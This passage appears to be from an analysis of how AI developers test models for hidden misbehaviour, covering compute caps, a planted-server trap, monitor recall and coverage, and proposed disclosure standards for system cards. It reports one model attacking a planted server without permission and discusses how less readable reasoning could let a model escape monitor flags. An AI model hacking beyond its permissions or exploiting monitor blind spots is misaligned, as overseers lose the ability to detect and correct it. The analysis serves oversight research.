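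The other option is a speed limit, such as a cap on the computing power that a company may use to train one model. It does not depend on anyone's judgement that a particular model is safe, so unread evidence cannot undermine it. This is a considerable advantage because reviewers cannot yet measure concealed misbehaviour well. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

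### Less evidence, easier to check

Developers could also run fewer tests and design them so that nobody has to interpret a transcript. OpenAI came close to this in its planted-server test, where it put a second solution string on a server the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra mounted none.

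A test of this kind can push coverage, recall and confirmation close to 100%. If a misaligned model would misbehave in the test half the time, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 5.3%. A clean result from scanning a vast set of transcripts with 30% recall lowers it only to about 8%.

This approach supports a narrower claim. OpenAI points out that the test involves two planted services in unusually difficult hacking challenges and provides limited evidence about other tasks. A model might ignore a planted server and still mislead its user about a failed software test. Developers would need many such traps, each aimed at a different kind of misbehaviour, and would still miss the kinds nobody had thought of. Open-ended transcripts remain useful for finding those, so this approach is best suited to supporting the specific claims in a safety argument.

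### What a developer should disclose

A reader needs five facts to apply the discounting model to a published claim. The table shows how far the two cards supply them.

| Fact | Opus 4.6 sandbagging check | GPT-6 Astra coding simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume produced | Sample of 1,000; no total | 54,218 tasks for each model |
| Share read by people | Grader's responses on flagged transcripts; no number | No figure; four examples |
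| Who chose the sample, and how | Anthropic, at random from four versions; no split | OpenAI, from past tasks that it could reconstruct |
| Scanner error rates | None | None for this simulation |
| Changes made after review | Dated list for the whole card; none on this check | Dated list, including new caveats on the alignment results |

Coverage is the share of all transcripts that people read. How those transcripts were selected determines whether a clean sample is evidence about the rest. A developer should report error rates separately for each kind of problem, because a single average would hide the difference between 100% and 2.1%. It should also explain how it measured them, including whether it used planted cases, a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or both.

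The list of changes should cover edits made before publication as well as after. OpenAI's dated list is a good start. Six days after release, the company added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a chart comparing models. Readers would also want to know what prompted those changes.

Publishing a table of what a monitor misses would help anyone who wants to evade it, perhaps including future models that train on public text. A developer could instead publish ranges and give the exact figures to outside reviewers.

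### Rewriting one claim

In its launch summary, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a difference much too large to be chance. OpenAI uses this result to support the claim that Astra is better aligned, but flags can also fall because the monitor catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra.

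This is a real possibility, because OpenAI identified misalignment in the simulation by judging the models' written reasoning. The same card reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative than Sol's. A version that met the disclosure standard might read as follows, with letters for the figures that OpenAI has not published:

We took 54,218 past coding tasks from our own staff and had each model produce a new final turn, with an AI system simulating the tools. We chose tasks that we could reconstruct and that involved at least one tool call. Our monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as serious. People read A of these 107 turns and confirmed B. They also read C unflagged turns, drawn at random, and found D problems the monitor had missed. On planted examples of unauthorised access, data deletion and false reporting, the monitor caught E% of Astra's cases and F%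 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. After outside reviewers commented, we changed G. The results compare the two models on our internal coding work and do not measure how often either misbehaves elsewhere.

Until OpenAI fills in the letters, an accurate one-sentence summary is that the monitor raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol, but Astra may be harder for the monitor to read.
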